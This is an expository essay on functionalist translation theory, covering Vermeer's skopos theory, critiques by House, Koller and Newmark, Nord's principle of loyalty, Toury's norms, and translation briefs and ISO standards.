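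A passage in the *Odyssey* illustrates the purpose of the coherence rule. In A. T. Murray's version, a woman folds a tunic and hangs it "on a peg beside the corded bedstead". Each word has a basis in the Greek, but a modern reader will wonder why she folds a garment that will fall open again on the peg. Vermeer suggests that Homer meant a rack jutting out from the bed, which could hold a folded tunic the way a chair back holds trousers. A translator who mentions such a rack would depart from the usual dictionary word but give readers a scene they can picture.

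A translator may break the coherence rule when the purpose requires it. In Homer's epic, Odysseus hardens a wooden stake in the fire before he blinds the Cyclops. Vermeer thinks the wood would have scorched, but he notes that translators normally keep such oddities when they translate the epic as a work of art. Whether to reproduce a misprint, however, depends on the purpose. Someone translating a document for a study of its errors would keep the misprint.

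Fidelity requires agreement between the message the translator received, the translator's interpretation of it, and the message as the translator puts it to the new readers. Vermeer ranks fidelity last because readers first need a text they can understand, and they normally don't compare a translation with its source. Fidelity is still required, but in Schäffner's summary the rule alone demands only that "some relationship must remain" between the two texts.

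Vermeer himself raises the difficult case of a medieval chronicle, which reports that a comet appeared and that terrified people tried to secure their belongings because they took it as a sign of war. Modern readers will smile at this. To frighten them as the comet frightened people then, a translator could replace it with a declaration of war by a foreign power. Vermeer says we could translate this way but don't. He concedes that in many cases, perhaps most, translators currently put agreement with the source text's wording above cultural coherence for the new readers. Advertising is the exception, since translators often adapt brochures heavily to make them sell.

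The theory can accommodate this case, although it looks like evidence against the order of the rules. If readers want to know what the chronicler wrote, the purpose requires the translator to keep the comet, and the text makes sense to them as a record of an old belief. But this answer moves fidelity from the bottom of the list into the purpose at the top, so the ranking decides very little until somebody has described the purpose in some detail.

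### Constant and changed function

Schäffner gives the German term *Funktionskonstanz* (constant function) for cases where the target text has the same purpose as the source text, and *Funktionsänderung* (changed function) for cases where its purpose is different.

A translation can keep a text's function while changing its wording. Vermeer's example is an English business letter of 1944 in which Alfred Green answers an enquiry about the firm Henry Parker and Son. "I have no cause to doubt their solvency," he writes. The suggested German version calls the firm *kapitalkräftig*, "financially strong", and of good repute. It reads like a German business letter, and it keeps Green's request for confidentiality and his refusal to accept any liability. But it is more definite than Green's cautious English, and a German supplier deciding whether to grant credit might have wanted that caution. Even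 when a text's purpose stays the same, a translator has to work out which details serve it.

Vermeer claims that changes of function are "by far the more frequent case", but that depends on how finely one divides functions. The first readers of *Don Quixote* shared a world with the nostalgia for knights that it satirizes, while modern readers enjoy it as information about that satire, and Vermeer counts this as a change of function. He also compares the *Iliad* in Homer's day with television soaps. By this standard, a Spaniard who reads Cervantes in Spanish today also gives the book a new function, and function rarely stays constant anywhere. A coarser division is more useful to translators. Under it, a manual that is still used as a manual has kept its function, even if its new readers differ from the old ones in many ways.

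The book's German obituary, an example it takes from the linguists Diller and Kornelius, involves a more practical difference. Suppose that the notice opens with two lines of verse, announces that Anna Weber has died after a long illness, names six relatives "in stiller Trauer" ("in silent mourning"), and gives the time of the funeral. An English translation might have either of two purposes:

- To show British readers what German obituaries are like, the translator keeps the verse, the order, the list of relatives and the set phrase, even if "in silent mourning" sounds stiff in English. The stiffness is part of what the readers want to see.
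- To tell people in Britain that Anna Weber has died, the translator uses the form of a British death notice. The name, the date and the funeral have to be there, while the verse and the set phrase can go.

British notices often say "family flowers only", but the translator of this one could not add those words just because they are usual, since they would tell mourners something the family had not said. The translator may change the form to suit the purpose but must keep the facts under the fidelity rule. Reiss and Vermeer add that if the form changes enough, the result becomes an adaptation or a paraphrase rather than an imitation of the source text. Where that point lies depends first on the purpose and then on what a culture accepts as translation.

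The American campaign speech is a similar example, and both of its translations can be into Spanish. One is for Spanish-speaking Puerto Ricans whom a presidential candidate wants to win over, and the other is for newspaper readers in Spain who want to know what the candidate said. If a joke about a rival falls flat in Spanish, the campaign's translator might replace it with one that gets a laugh, preferably after asking the candidate. In the newspaper, the same replacement would be a false report. The newspaper's translator may also have to explain an allusion that voters would catch at once. The campaign version has to make a promise sound attractive to voters, while the newspaper version needs above all to convey exactly what the candidate promised.

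The speech is an operative text in Reiss's classification whatever the translation is for, so its type can't determine the translation. Reiss and Vermeer therefore treat text type, genre, the function of the target text and the method of translation as four separate factors. They mention two further uses of the speech. A teacher might want a version for a class on American rhetoric, and a translator writing for Germans might tone down the sentiment. A translator who knows only the target language can't tell which of these the client wants.

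### Adequacy and equivalence

If the target text may have a purpose of its own, critics need a standard other than likeness to the source text. Reiss, who wrote this part of the 1984 book, calls this standard adequacy. A translation is adequate if the translator has consistently chosen words that suit its purpose. Equivalence is a relation between the finished source and target texts, which are equivalent if they can achieve the same communicative function at the same level in their two cultures. On these definitions, equivalence is the special case of adequacy in which the purpose requires both texts to serve the same function.

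Reiss distinguishes several kinds of translation, each of which can be adequate:

| Kind | What the translator keeps | A typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Interlinear | every word, in the source order | studying the structure of an unfamiliar language |
| Literal | words and grammar, within the rules of the target language | checking what a language student has understood |
| Philological | the author's way of addressing the first readers, even if the result sounds unnatural | informing readers about the source text |
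| Communicative | content, form and effect, as far as possible | everyday or literary use, like that of the source text |
| Creative | new ideas, for which the translator has to coin words | bringing Heidegger or Freud into another language |

Reiss thinks equivalence is a fair standard only for communicative translations, the kind she describes as the present ideal. A critic shouldn't fault an interlinear version of a poem for failing to work as a poem. Kemp said he meant his Baudelaire translation only as an aid to comprehension, so Stackelberg judged it by the wrong standard, whether or not he was right about *aber*.

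Equivalence also changes with time. French translators of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries adapted ancient plays to the manners of their own day, and their audiences may well have regarded the results as equivalent. Reiss says we would probably call them travesties. In her view, discussing whether two texts are equivalent makes sense only in relation to the conditions under which the translator worked.

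Adequacy is a weak standard when the purpose is open to question. The Spanish writer Pedro Antonio de Alarcón retold a bawdy Andalusian folktale in *El sombrero de tres picos* in a way that would not offend sheltered young ladies. In one passage Don Eugenio shouts that he has often said he needs no advice. In a 1954 German translation, he shouts that he shits on the advice. Reiss finds the translation not equivalent to the Spanish but adequate to the translator's goal of making the story bawdy again. A critic who accepts this goal can only ask whether the swearing is consistent. Adequacy offers no basis for judging whether a translator should undo what the author set out to do.

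### When nobody states a purpose

Skopos theory might seem to leave a translator unable to proceed if the client says only "translate this". Schäffner writes that unless someone specifies the skopos of the target text, "translation cannot, properly speaking, be carried out at all". Parts of the 1984 book sound equally strict. The first step in its decision process is to set the skopos, which requires the translator to assess the audience. According to the book, if the audience is unknown, it is impossible to decide whether a given function makes sense for it.

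Vermeer's 1989 essay makes more allowance for commissions that state no purpose. He writes that clients normally give explicit instructions, such as "Please translate the accompanying text", but seldom say what the text is for, though the situation usually makes this clear. Unless somebody says otherwise, a technical article about an astronomical discovery is to become a technical article for astronomers. Similarly, if a company wants a business letter translated, the translator may assume that the company will use it as a business letter. Vermeer says that when no purpose is specified, one can often speak of an "implicit (or implied) skopos".

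Schäffner's statement is compatible with this only if the situation can specify the skopos. She probably meant that it can, since her previous sentence says that a commission should state the skopos "explicitly or implicitly". Taken alone, her wording is stricter than Vermeer's view. A translator can still translate when the client states no purpose, as long as the translator can infer what the client wants.

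Some of the strictness comes from failing to separate a claim about concepts from a claim about practice. The conceptual claim is that every translation has a purpose. Vermeer says that a "translation" without a skopos would by definition not be a translation. To translators who insist that they just translate what is in the source text, he replies that this is also a goal, and probably the one that most literary translators have traditionally set themselves. He even allows an observer to assign a skopos to a translation afterwards. Under so broad a definition, no translator can lack a purpose, so the claim can't help anyone choose between two versions.

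The practical claim is that translators should know the purpose and act on it. When the purpose is only implied, they can infer it from evidence such as the kind of text and the client's business. They can also learn a good deal about the likely readers from a publisher's other books. Vermeer accepts that the audience is often a "fuzzy set", but he insists that it exists. He notes that writers often judge their readers' level of education by their own, whether or not they realise it. This partly answers the worry in the 1984 book about unknown audiences, since a translator can usually make a reasonable guess about the readers without knowing who they are individually.

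Vermeer's last example shows that a situation can imply a translation's purpose. An old French textbook tells of a will that was folded while the ink was wet, leaving a blot that may or may not be an apostrophe. The will leaves two nephews either "deux cent mille francs" (two hundred thousand francs) each or "à chacun d'eux cent mille francs" (one hundred thousand francs to each of them). If a German court needs a translation, the judge has to understand the ambiguity, so the translator should explain both readings in a note. If the story is a minor incident in a novel, a note would spoil it. The translator might instead invent a similar ambiguity that works in German, such as a comma that may or may not belong in a figure. The client would not have to state either purpose, since a translator who knew, for example, that the text was evidence in a lawsuit would know to explain both readings.

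An implied purpose settles the general approach better than the details. Vermeer admits that when several variants seem equally suitable, translators can rely on little more than intuition, however specific the skopos is. Dan's message to Marie is plainly meant to warn her about the water, which rules out a version with scholarly notes on English informality. But the translator can't tell from that purpose whether the two call each other "tu".

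In Vermeer's everyday examples of an implied purpose, an article remains an article and a letter remains a letter. When no purpose is stated, he assumes that the translation keeps the function of the source text, although the 1984 book describes changed function as the more frequent case. The two positions are compatible because the book treats the expectation of constant function as a rule of a particular culture, not as part of translation as such. Vermeer likewise writes in 1989 that implied purposes "will be assumed in our culture". His default is therefore only as reliable as the convention that clients and translators share.

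### Closeness as a cultural default

The 1984 book describes a second convention, which Reiss and Vermeer call imitation. In the modern West, people expect a translation to be "functionally and formally as close to the source text as possible", in line with its purpose. Reiss and Vermeer relate this to Nida's "closest natural equivalent" but do not adopt his ranking of form and style. They do not regard imitation as a law of translation. Medieval translators, according to the book, moved stories into their own world, much as medieval painters set the birth of Jesus in Europe.

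The translator can follow both this convention and the implied purpose by settling the purpose first. "As close as possible" has no definite meaning until the purpose is known. "It is forbidden to cross the lines" is closer to the railway sign in form, while "Don't cross the lines" is closer in function. Once the purpose is clear, closeness can decide between versions that serve it equally well. If the German obituary is to announce a death in Britain, for instance, the verse can go because British readers would find it out of place. The words "after a long illness" can stay, because they would fit in a British notice and the convention favours closeness.

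Reiss's text types also help here. The book says that her 1971 rules apply to individual cases within the limits set by the purpose and by a culture's translation practice. Schäffner likewise finds the typology helpful mainly where the function stays constant, and Vermeer assumes that it does unless someone says otherwise. A translator with no brief can therefore infer the purpose from the situation and, if nothing suggests a change, assume that the target text should have the same function as the source text. The text type then indicates whether content, form or effect is most important to preserve, and the translator keeps everything else as close to the source text as that function allows. Neither Reiss nor Vermeer sets this out as a procedure, but it follows from what they wrote between 1971 and 1989.

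Sometimes a translator has too little information to infer a purpose, as when a client sends a single page with no heading and then can't be reached. Closeness to the original can then become the purpose itself. Vermeer calls maximally faithful imitation a legitimate skopos, and he allows translators to set their own commission, giving the example "I will translate this keeping close to the original". This is consistent with his aim of freeing translators from enforced literalness, because he objected to literal translation done out of habit, by people who did not realise that they had a choice. A translator who chooses closeness for lack of information might produce the same page as a habitual literalist, but only the former would see a reason to revise it on learning that it was for a museum label.

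Vermeer asks clients to give detailed information about the purpose whenever they can, so that translators don't have to guess. He also wants the translator, as the expert, to negotiate with a client who has a mistaken idea of how the text will come across abroad. He admits that this involves "a degree of wishful thinking". When a purpose is stated, it takes precedence over both the implied purpose and the expectation of closeness. This is sensible when the client knows best what the translation is for, but the same rule applies when the author of the source text would have rejected the client's purpose.

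## 1977 to 2017: The defence of the source text and Nord's principle of loyalty

Many scholars thought skopos theory gave the source text too little authority. Juliane House and Werner Koller, both in Germany, kept equivalence as the standard and tried to define it more exactly than Nida had. Christiane Nord accepted Vermeer's theory but limited the purposes a translator may serve.

### Overt and covert translation

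In *A Model for Translation Quality Assessment* (1977), House judges a translation by comparing its function with that of the source text. She analyses both texts in detail, including the relationship between writer and reader, and treats mismatches as errors. She expects different things of the translator depending on how closely the source text is tied to its own culture and audience.

One of House's examples is a speech that Winston Churchill gave in Bradford in 1942. He was speaking to British people in the middle of a war, not to Germans reading the speech decades later. She calls the translation of such a text overt, because it openly remains a translation. The translator stays close to the speech so that German readers can see how Churchill encouraged his listeners, although the translation will not encourage those readers in the same way.

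Another example is a letter from the president of an investment company to its shareholders. German shareholders have to act on it as English-speaking ones do, and they have no interest in how English business letters work. House calls this kind of translation covert, because it should read like a letter originally written in German. The translator applies a "cultural filter", adjusting the letter to German habits of communication where these differ from English ones. House wants evidence of such a difference, and without it she regards the adjusted text as a "covert version" and not as a translation. She also excludes texts that openly take on a new purpose, such as children's editions of classics, which she calls "overt versions". Vermeer had wanted his theory to include such editions.

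House starts from the source text and Vermeer from the purpose, but they are closer in practice, since House later accepted that any text may need an overt translation for a special purpose. The shareholders' letter, for example, would need one if it became evidence in a lawsuit. Nord (2018), in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium*, still counts House as a supporter of equivalence, though of a differentiated kind. House's distinction between overt and covert translation is useful to a translator without a brief, who can often tell whether the author is addressing the people who will read the translation. Churchill was not speaking to later generations of Germans, so his speech calls for an overt translation, while Dan's message calls for a covert one because he is writing to Marie.

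### Koller's five kinds of equivalence

Koller thought that calling two texts equivalent means little until one says in what respect. In *Einführung in die Übersetzungswissenschaft* (1979), "introduction to translation studies", he distinguished five kinds of equivalence. Dan's message can illustrate them:

- Denotative equivalence concerns the things and events a text refers to, such as the three hours without water.
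- Connotative equivalence concerns the associations of the words, including their register. "Hassle" and "inconvenience" can refer to the same thing, but only "hassle" is casual.
- Text-normative equivalence concerns the conventions for a kind of text. A French text message should look like one, just as a French contract should look like a contract.
- Pragmatic equivalence concerns what the particular readers know and need. It is a reason to change the floor number for somebody from Lyon.
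- Formal equivalence concerns features such as rhyme, rhythm and wordplay, which hardly matter here. Koller's term is narrower than Nida's, which also covers content.

A translator can seldom achieve all five, so Koller asks for an order of priority that suits each text. In *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation*, which Viktoria Taki reprinted with a Greek translation in 2018, Nord asks who is supposed to set that order. For Koller, the translator derives it from the text and its situation, which is close to Reiss's advice to protect whatever the dominant function depends on.

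Koller disagrees with the functionalists about how far a translator may depart from the source text to serve a purpose. According to Schäffner, he held in 1990 that the source text is the yardstick for all "translation proper", whatever the purpose. On this view, a campaign translator who replaces a candidate's joke stops translating at that point and starts adapting. In 1995 Koller complained that the contours of translation were becoming "steadily vaguer", in a passage that Nord quotes in her preface to Reiß and Vermeer.

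Functionalists prefer a wide definition of translation. Schäffner explains that once one asks what a translation is for, paraphrase and explanation become ordinary parts of translating. Nord adds that defenders of equivalence have had to stretch the term to cover what professionals do, until it means only that two texts are related in some way. The dispute is partly about the word "translation", but clients rely on that word, and someone who asks for a translation and receives an adaptation may have no way of noticing. Yet a narrow definition gives clients limited protection. Nord points to postcolonial research showing that belief in equivalence never stopped translators, or the people who hired them, from manipulating texts.

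### Newmark and the name of Eton

Peter Newmark objected that functionalism oversimplifies. In Schäffner's summary, he thought it emphasised the message at the expense of richness of meaning and of the source text's authority. He also insisted that words are "all that is there, on the page", a remark Pym quotes and discusses in *Exploring Translation Theories* (2014). Newmark (1991) concedes that a close translation can make readers laugh or feel embarrassed when the author intended neither. But if the translator writes what the author might have written as a master of the target language, he argues, readers can find the deficiencies only by comparing the language of the two texts.

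Newmark's charge is easiest to assess in an example from the functionalists Hans Hönig and Paul Kußmaul. They proposed that a translator should be as precise as the function of the translation requires, and no more. They illustrated this with two English sentences, the second slightly shortened here. The table also gives the part of the German that replaces "Eton":

| English sentence | German for "Eton", in English |
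|---|---|
| In Parliament he fought for equality, but he sent his son to Eton. | one of the English elite schools |
| His mother could not afford to send him to Eton any more. | one of the expensive private schools |

Newmark replied that these versions make the translator look unaware of Eton's importance as an institution and teach the reader nothing about it. Kirsten Malmkjær objected that the translator could leave the name alone, because a German reader can already infer from "could not afford" that Eton is expensive. Pym adds that both versions only spell out what English readers would think of anyway, which brings them close to Nida's dynamic equivalence.

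Newmark is right about the name, because a reader who sees "one of the English elite schools" can't look the school up or recognise it in another book. "Eton, one of the English elite schools" would keep both the name and the point of the sentence by adding one word. But Newmark's objection hardly refutes functionalism, because a functionalist can choose the same wording for readers who are curious about Britain. It does show that a translator who considers only what the sentence needs can easily discard something a reader would have liked to keep.

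### Does a purpose suit literature?

Mary Snell-Hornby, whose own approach has much in common with functionalism, argued in 1990 that skopos theory needed rethinking before it could fully apply to literature. The situation and function of a novel are more complex than those of a manual, and its style matters more. Other critics worry that a translator who assigns a purpose to a literary text, such as a poem, restricts the ways different readers can interpret it.

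Vermeer replied, in Schäffner's account, that authors also write with some function or limited set of functions in mind. Readers may later use the text in ways nobody foresaw, and the same is true of a translation. This is a good answer to the fear that a purpose fixes how people will read a text, but it doesn't help with meanings the translator has already removed. If a line of verse has two senses and the translator keeps one, readers of the target text may discover new senses, but they cannot recover the missing one. A functionalist can make preserving the ambiguity part of the purpose. Closeness to the source text then returns as part of the skopos, as with Vermeer's comet.

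Nord describes a more practical test by the Brazilian translator Maurício Mendonça Cardozo, who translated Theodor Storm's novella *Der Schimmelreiter* into Portuguese twice. One version, whose title means "The amazing story of the man with the white horse", keeps the setting on Germany's North Sea coast. The other, "The wild centaur", moves the story to the *sertão*, the dry interior of north-eastern Brazil. Cardozo calls both of them translations. The two versions show that a translator can treat a literary work in either way and that a stated purpose makes each choice understandable. They don't show that Koller was wrong to want a separate word for the second version, and readers expecting Storm's setting would want the cover to tell them it had been changed.

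### Can any translation count against the theory?

If every translation has a purpose by definition, no translation can be evidence against the claim that purpose determines translation. Pym explains that bad translations don't solve this problem. A bad translation might be one that fails to achieve its purpose, but critics can hardly accuse translators of missing a purpose if the translators define it themselves. When critics objected that not all actions have aims, Vermeer replied that people at least orient their actions towards intended aims, but this follows only from his definition of an action.

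In *Skopos theory: A retrospective assessment* (2010, reprinted in 2017), Andrew Chesterman considers the theory's empirical status problematic and asks whether it describes translation or prescribes how to do it. Pym quotes his verdict that the skopos rule explains little, because it assumes "optimally competent translators" in optimal working conditions. The rule is often wrong as a description of real translators, many of whom are short of time and follow habit. If it covers only experts with enough time and information, it is closer to advice than to a description.

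Functionalists can accept this and still defend the theory, because its advice can be tested even when the definition behind it cannot. For example, translators given different purposes for the same text should translate it differently. Pym suggests trying this in class with a short text that mentions Eton. Some groups would translate it for a left-wing history, others for a coffee-table book or to attract students. He asks what it would mean for skopos theory if their versions did not differ.

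Another consequence is that translators should serve readers better when they know what those readers need. Nord admits that empirical proof of what readers expect is hard to find, but she recommends a study by Marie-Louise Nobs, who used interviews and questionnaires to analyse responses to translated tourist information. She also quotes a 2017 article by Matilde Nisbeth Brøgger of Aarhus University on the leaflets that accompany medicines. Brøgger suggests that translators who feel that nobody listens to them deliver a text that could serve many functions but may not meet all the readers' needs. She finds this understandable, given the limits on time and money, but warns that patients could end up with problematic leaflets. Such research can support or weaken the advice to find out the purpose, but it can't test the claim that every translation has one.

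### Who may set the purpose?

The moral objection is more serious because it concerns what the theory would permit if everybody followed it. In 1996 Pym wrote that functionalism produced "mercenary experts" who would fight for any purpose that could pay them. Newmark called the idea that the end justifies the means "a kind of brutalism" and described translation as a "noble, truth-seeking activity". Pym thinks Newmark was unfair to Vermeer, who allowed as much accuracy as the purpose required. He adds that Newmark probably spoke for most people who employ translators.

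Pym gives two examples of awkward commissions. In one, a neo-Nazi party orders a new translation of *Mein Kampf* based on dynamic equivalence. In the other, a defence lawyer wants a translator to render a suicide note, supposedly by a child, so that nobody suspects a forgery. The court needs to see the note's strange wording, which may show who wrote it, but the lawyer wants that wording removed. Telling the translator to serve the purpose does not help until somebody decides whose purpose counts.

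Functionalists disagreed about who should decide a translation's purpose. Justa Holz-Mänttäri, who developed a related theory in Finland, left the decision to the trained translator as the expert in communication between cultures, and Vermeer leaned the same way. Nord usually lets the client set the purpose but allows the translator to refuse. She answers the moral objection that the theory permits any purpose by arguing that a general theory may do so, since nobody applies it directly. In her view, translators work in particular cultures and have to take into account what authors, clients and readers there already think a translation should be.

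### Loyalty and what readers expect

Nord introduced the principle of loyalty into skopos theory in 1989. In *Function plus Loyalty*, Nord (2007) defines loyalty as translators' responsibility to their partners (the author, the client and the readers). She contrasts it with fidelity, which is a relationship between texts. A translator who writes "fornication" wherever the Greek New Testament has *porneia* is faithful to the wording. But in Nord's reading, Paul means prostitution in one passage and incest in another, so using the same word for both distorts his meaning and gives readers who trust the translation the wrong idea of his appeal to the Corinthians.

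Her approach therefore combines function and loyalty. The translation has to work for its new readers, but the translator may accept only purposes that are compatible with the responsibility to all the partners. This does not mean doing what each of them wants, which would be impossible when they want different things. Loyalty asks translators to do the following:

- respect the author's intentions as far as they can establish them, and never turn them into their opposite
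- foresee where one of the partners might misunderstand what kind of translation this is
- explain their purpose and method when these depart from what people expect
- argue with a client whose purpose would betray the author or the readers, and if necessary turn down the job

Whether a translation misleads anyone depends largely on convention. Most readers never see the source text, so they rely on their beliefs about what translations in their culture are usually like, which Nord calls their "subjective theories". Readers in one culture may expect a translation to give the author's exact opinion. Readers elsewhere may expect it to copy the source text's formal features, praise an archaic style, or want a readable book. Some conventions determine whether people accept a text as a translation at all, and others govern details such as proper names. Nord describes loyalty as an empty slot that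 the conventions of the two cultures fill for each translation. The same change can therefore be loyal in one country and disloyal in another.

An explanation can also make an unconventional translation loyal. In 1999 Nord and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, published a German New Testament meant to make the texts' foreignness understandable without removing it. They coined the word *Vorhochzeit*, "pre-wedding", for the time when a bridegroom celebrates with his friends before the wedding, so that readers would not picture a modern wedding day. They put the word "new" in brackets where they had added it to a sentence about creation. They also wrote of a "sex scandal" in Corinth. One reviewer accused them of acting as masters of the word instead of its servants, and another called the modernisation "completely idiotic".

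Nord replied that the preface had explained the purpose and the method, so critics could judge only whether the translation achieved that purpose. The preface is a good defence against a charge of deception, but a reviewer may still ask whether the purpose was sensible and whether "sex scandal" gives a fair idea of Paul's tone.

### Documentary and instrumental translation

Nord's best-known distinction, between documentary and instrumental translation, helps translators tell readers what they are getting. A documentary translation tells readers about a source text and how it works, or once worked, for its own audience. An instrumental translation serves the new readers directly, with the same function as the source text or a similar one. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, Nord (2005) considers neither better in general.

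Suppose a Brazilian student needs a translated school report to apply for a scholarship at a German university. The translator produces a documentary translation, which shows the university what a Brazilian school thought of the student, and adds an explanation of the Brazilian marks. Converting the report into the format and grades of a German school-leaving certificate would make it easier to read, but also misleading.

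A list of hotels in Bremen shows the opposite need. The German text welcomes guests with a proverb that people sleep as they make their beds, only to set a friendly tone. The published English version has "As you make your bed so you must lie on it", which sounds as if the visitor made a mistake by coming to Bremen. An instrumental translation would drop the proverb and might wish guests a good night's rest after a long walk through the city. A documentary translation could keep the proverb and explain that Germans use it as a cheerful opening, but few tourists would want the explanation.

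Translators can also make this choice for a single phrase. An American journalist compares a Mandarin tone to calling to shore while "wading into the waters of Maine". Readers who don't know that the water is ice-cold will miss the point of the comparison. The translator can write "the icy waters of Maine" or keep the original wording and explain it in a note.

The genre of a source text does not determine the purpose of its translation. Nord disagrees with Elena Ferran Larraz, who holds that the brief for legal translation between experts is always to secure the text's legal effects. A statute in a country with two official languages has to be binding in both. But a lawyer may want a foreign judgment translated only to find out what the court decided, and that translation needs no legal force.

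Documentary translation resembles House's overt translation, and instrumental translation resembles her covert translation. They differ mainly in that House looks first at the source text and Nord at the brief. When the two cultures are very far apart, Nord calls documentary translation "always" a good solution, because it is not presented as addressing the new readers directly. The drawback is that an appeal becomes information about an appeal. This is acceptable for an ancient letter, but from a documentary version of Dan's message, Marie would learn that her landlord had apologised in casual English without quite receiving an apology herself.

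### A publisher's purpose against an author's

The Nicaraguan priest Ernesto Cardenal visited Cuba after the revolution and published *En Cuba* in 1972. The book is openly partisan and enthusiastic about Fidel Castro's changes, and Cardenal dedicated it to the Cuban people "y a Fidel". A German translation appeared the same year. According to Nord, it reads like a moderate and fairly objective travel report, with constant reminders that things are not as good as they look. The translation also omits the dedication. Nord thinks the publisher may not have dared to confront West German readers with a "pro-Communist" author.

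The translation may well have worked for the publisher, since it gave German readers a coherent book that they were likely to accept and that was still recognisably related to Cardenal's. Skopos theory offers little basis for an objection without the principle of loyalty, which provides two. First, Cardenal probably expected the translation to convey his views and could not check whether it did. Second, German readers were likely to conclude that he was critical of Castro, and they had no reason to suspect that this impression came from the translation.

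Nord holds that the translator should have argued the point with the publisher and might even have refused the commission. Before refusing, the translator could have proposed that the publisher print Cardenal's enthusiasm in full and add a foreword rejecting his politics, which would have protected the firm without deceiving anybody. A shortened edition might also have been acceptable if Cardenal had agreed and the publisher had marked it as shortened on the title page. Refusal is a last resort, partly because the publisher can hire someone else.

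The principle is less clear in a case from Nord's own work. In a 1979 book on philosophies of education, the Spanish author Octavi Fullat sums up the positivism of several philosophers with "es para vomitar" ("it makes you want to vomit"). Nord and Peter Härtl translated this into German as "ist schwer zu ertragen" ("is hard to bear"), because the cruder phrase would have damaged Fullat's standing among German academics. Nord says that Fullat would probably have insisted on the literal translation if they had asked him. She still considers the change loyal, since he was an expert in educational philosophy and not in translation or German culture.

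The two cases differ in that Fullat still condemns positivism in German, while Cardenal's political position is nearly reversed. But Fullat's translators also softened an author's tone without his consent, and they expected him to object. Nord's demand for openness suggests that they should have told him about the risk and let him decide whether to take it. Loyalty gives a firm answer when a client wants to misrepresent an author's position, but when the translator only thinks that the author has made a mistake, the answer depends heavily on the translator's judgement.

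### Toury's norms and the missing brief

Nord's argument depends on what readers expect of a translation, and the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury studied such expectations as facts about a culture. He began in the 1970s with novels translated into Hebrew between 1930 and 1945. Very few of them matched their source texts completely, yet the receiving culture seldom regarded them as bad translations. Toury concluded that scholars should work out which norms translators followed by studying the texts that a culture accepts as translations, rather than decide in advance how close a translation has to be.

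A norm in this sense is a shared idea of what is proper. It is weaker than an absolute rule but stronger than a personal habit, and translators who break it may face criticism. The most basic norm concerns whether translators lean towards the norms of the source text or those of the target culture. Toury calls the first tendency "adequacy", which is almost the reverse of what Reiss means by the word, and the second "acceptability". He found the balance varies between cultures and periods.

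Loyalty gives translators a reason to follow their culture's norms, which common practice alone does not. If clients and readers count on a norm, a translator who departs from it without telling them misleads them. This matters most when there is no brief. Nord gives the example of a client who says only "Could you please translate this text by Wednesday!" She advises the translator to ask, look for clues, or rely on experience of similar jobs. If none of this reveals a special purpose, the translator still knows what people in that culture usually mean by a translation, and the client has given no sign of wanting anything else.

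Pym reports that Basil Hatim suggests this usual meaning is as much equivalence as possible. People in our societies expect it unless something indicates otherwise, so a translator would need to analyse the purpose only in special cases. Pym replies that this may no longer hold for work such as interpreting conversations or the subtitles that fans make for films. As of 2014, he knew of no study that had tested either claim. Hatim's default is plausible for a letter or a newspaper article, but it leaves open which of Koller's five kinds of equivalence should come first. It also requires translators who depart from equivalence to say so. If they move Storm's novella from the North Sea coast to Brazil, for example, they have to tell readers, who would otherwise expect the original setting.

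## Translation briefs and industry standards up to 2024

Professional translators and their clients largely record Vermeer's purpose in briefs and agreed lists of specifications. A brief can be as short as two sentences, as in an Australian example for a translation into the translator's "LOTE" (language other than English). The client is the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and the translations will appear on its website "as information for prospective international students and their parents".

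The English passage is hardly longer. Under the heading "UNSW at a glance", it calls the university one of Australia's leading ones, founded in 1949, ranked among the top 60 in the world and renowned for its graduates and its research. Much the same words could come from an encyclopedia or a speech. The brief helps with at least three decisions that the passage leaves open:

1. A Korean translator has to choose a verb ending for each sentence, and the ending shows how politely the writer is addressing the reader. An encyclopedia would use the plain ending. A university writing to students it hopes to attract, and to parents who may be paying, would use a polite one.
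2. On its own website the university is recommending itself, so the praise should sound convincing in the target language. If an education ministry wanted to see how Australian universities advertise, the translator would keep the boasts as they are, however odd they sounded.
3. Applicants have to search for the university and write its name on forms. The translator should therefore keep "UNSW" and the English name beside any translated name. In a novel, the translated name alone might do.

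The brief also doesn't name a country, so a Spanish translator doesn't know whether to write for readers in Madrid or Bogotá. It doesn't specify which ranking puts the university in the top 60, or in what year, although the page may stay online for a long time. The Victorian Government's *Preparing content for web translations* advises clients to send the translator more than the main text, including navigation words, captions and image descriptions. Clients should also say that the translation is for a website and ask the provider to check it again once it is on the site. This check is sensible because Arabic text that is correct in the translator's file can appear in the wrong order online.

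### What the ISO standards ask the two sides to agree

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published three standards that bear on briefs. ISO 17100, from 2015, sets requirements for translation providers, who can obtain certification under it. It emphasises specifications but, as Crossley explains in *ISO 11669*, leaves companies to work out for themselves how to write them. Barros (2017), in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, paraphrases its requirements one by one. The provider's dealings with the client go roughly as follows:

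1. The provider analyses the enquiry to find out what the client wants and whether it has the people and technology to do the job.
2. It sends a quotation with the price, the languages, the delivery date and the format.
3. The two sides make an agreement, and the provider keeps a record of it. If they agreed orally, they need written confirmation. Later changes need everyone's agreement too.
4. The provider tries to obtain any further information it needs, for example about difficult points in the source text.
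5. When the text arrives, the provider checks that it matches what the two sides agreed.

The translator then has to meet eight groups of requirements, including terminology, accurate meaning, style and format. The eighth covers the translation's end users and purpose. Afterwards a second person compares the translation with the source text and checks that it suits its purpose.

*MQM-DQF* (2018), a conference tutorial on measuring translation quality, criticizes ISO 17100 for governing how people work without being able to guarantee what they produce. It adds that clients accept most translations on trust. At one large company, nobody ever checks 95 per cent of the text. Barros found a related gap in interviews with staff of the United Nations language services in New York. The services met 47.5 per cent of the ISO requirements fully and another 47.5 per cent partly. The failures all concerned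 verifying before delivery that the translation meets its specifications.

ISO 11669 is guidance, mainly for people who order translations. According to its foreword in ISO's *Translation projects* (2024), the new edition puts more emphasis on the responsibility that client and provider share for the specifications. The final draft, ISO's *Translation projects* (2023), recommends that they work through a list of parameters, meaning the aspects of a job on which they may need to agree. There are 29 of these, in three groups:

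- content, such as the languages and regions, the audience, the purpose, the register and how fully the translation should correspond to the source text
- process, such as the technology and the quality checks
- other matters, such as risks, reference material, confidentiality, delivery and pay

The draft also defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" refers to what is customary among the people involved. A specification is a requirement that the parties have defined and agreed on. The university's unspoken wish for polite Korean could thus be a requirement from the start, but it becomes a specification only when somebody states it and the other side accepts it. An implied requirement closely resembles Vermeer's implied purpose, but the draft adds a step in which the client can confirm or correct it.

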